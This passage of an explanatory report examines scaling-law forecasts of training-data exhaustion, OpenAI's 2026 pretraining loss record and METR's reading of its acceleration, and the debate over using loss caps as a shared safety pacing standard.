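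For a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, the compute a single run would need to use all of it depends on the scaling law.

| Conversion from compute to tokens | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, refitted Chinchilla constants | $3.9\times10^{28}$ |
| Compute-optimal, constants as first printed | $2.6\times10^{27}$ |
| Over-training at 1,000 tokens per parameter | $5.4\times10^{26}$ |

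The top two rows differ by a factor of 15. If the compute of the largest runs grows fourfold a year, using the faulty constants would bring the date forward by about two years, and over-training at 1,000 tokens per parameter would bring it forward by about three. The size of the stock matters about as much. Under the refitted law, moving from the low end to the high end of the stock's interval multiplies the compute by about 110, which takes 3.4 years at the same growth rate.

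The forecast has already changed once for reasons unrelated to the constants. Under the first version, from 2022, high-quality text would run out before 2026. By 2024, researchers had found that well-filtered web pages could replace much of the curated text and that training for a few epochs on the same text did little harm, so the usable stock was larger than first assumed.

We do not yet know whether text written by models can further enlarge the supply of training data. Patel and Han did not test this. They warn that if the gains from such text turned out to be small, the main source of progress in pre-training would stall, but they know of no particular reason to expect small gains.

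### OpenAI's loss record

A shortage of text should eventually cause the loss to flatten. In 2026, the first year of the projected window, OpenAI's losses instead fell faster, according to figures that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using the loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough.

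*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. All these figures are far below the irreducible loss of 1.8 nats in the refitted Chinchilla law because code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so constants fitted to web text don't apply here.

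METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

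A standard scaling law would suggest a gradual slowdown instead. If loss above $E$ falls as $C^{-s}$ and compute grows at a steady rate $g$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -s\,g\,(L - E)$$

The yearly fall in loss is proportional to the remaining reducible loss, so it should get smaller. To make it seven times larger with the same recipe, the logarithm of compute would have to grow more than seven times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow over 16,000-fold a year, which is infeasible. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, a 17-fold yearly increase would be roughly enough.

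How to interpret the break depends heavily on what OpenAI was doing before it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. A model known as Spud, from around March 2026, then combined two years of accumulated research, and further scale-ups followed quickly because the computing capacity was already available. On this account, the steep line mostly reflects the release of that backlog. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

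The record fits that account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and METR's slow line averages that early drop with a long flat stretch. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Its loss was about the same as that of the later GPT-5.5, so scale could still lower the loss during those years. The loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to a model at 0.76 by November 2026, a rate between METR's two slopes.

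The flat stretch may also hide progress. If OpenAI over-trained smaller models after GPT-4 to save on serving costs, better training recipes could have made models cheaper to serve instead of lowering their loss, and a plot of loss against release date would not show that improvement.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would be the most helpful evidence for settling the argument. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, scale would explain the break, but if they lay well below it, the training recipe would have improved.

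### Tokenizers, test text and the unknown floor

The measurements have drawn several objections. One, raised in Don't Worry About the Vase, is that the losses may not be corrected for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on this code, the loss would rise by about 0.045 nats, which is as much as it fell in two years at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change would therefore make the loss seem to fall more slowly after GPT-4 than it did. It would not by itself make the loss fall faster in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

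The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Noise from a small test set should partly cancel when models are compared on the same text, but a systematic error would not. For example, if the training text has come to include more code, or code more like OpenAI's, losses on this set would fall faster than losses on text in general.

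In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixed collection. All the text was written after the models' training data ended, and Ivanov corrected the losses for the tokenizer. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the relation between loss and capability hardly depended on which set Ivanov used. This makes code a reasonable test text for open models, but it doesn't show what changed in OpenAI's training data.

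Another difficulty is that the irreducible loss is unknown, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list among the problems that Pachocki's own post acknowledges. The assumed floor strongly affects any conversion of the fall in loss into a multiple of compute. For illustration, with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 13 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 125 times as much if it is 0.65. Earlier sections showed that even controlled runs determine $E$ poorly, and 13 models with different recipes would determine it much less precisely.

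### A change of recipe

OpenAI's record neither confirms nor refutes a Chinchilla-type law, because such a law predicts the loss for a given $N$ and $D$ only if the architecture, optimizer, text and tokenizer stay as they were in the fitted runs. When a developer changes these, the constants may change too, and the new model belongs to a different curve. The amount by which its loss falls below the old curve then measures how much the recipe improved. Refuting the law would require training a larger model with the old recipe and finding that its loss differs from the prediction.

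For the same reason, the law can't predict when a better recipe will arrive or how much it will help. Any projection over several years combines a scaling law with an assumption about future recipes, usually that they will improve at the past rate. Experiments support the scaling law, but the assumption is an ordinary trend extrapolation and can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's record shows. A forecaster who extended the 2022–2025 line through the end of 2026 would have expected a fall of about 0.02 in 2026 and missed most of the change, whether it came from a backlog of compute or new methods.

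Measuring an improvement still requires a scaling law fitted to a fixed training recipe. Davidson's calculation needs the old recipe's curve at the new model's loss, so the result is only as accurate as that extrapolation. Outsiders cannot do the calculation for OpenAI from the published losses alone, because the parameter counts, token counts and scaling curves remain private.

### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

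Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test text, so their loss levels can't be compared, but the difference in the curves' shapes gives some support to gw's explanation.

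*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But the large-scale reinforcement learning that follows has raised capability scores a lot while hardly changing the loss, so a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

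Improvements in loss and capability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of trend to four measures of capability. Three of the measures had accelerated, apparently when reasoning models arrived in 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch in OpenAI's losses. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers.

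When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the broad capability indices of Epoch AI and METR showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed in early December to explain the mismatch. They suggested that models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly the same, and OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much of their capability comes from this skill and how much from lower loss. The hypothesis does not explain why the loss fell faster.

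Ivanov's regression roughly estimates how much progress a loss forecast misses. It predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date, for reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in loss. If the same held for the leading closed models, even a perfect forecast of pre-training loss would miss about half of their progress, and a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of that progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into everything after pre-training.
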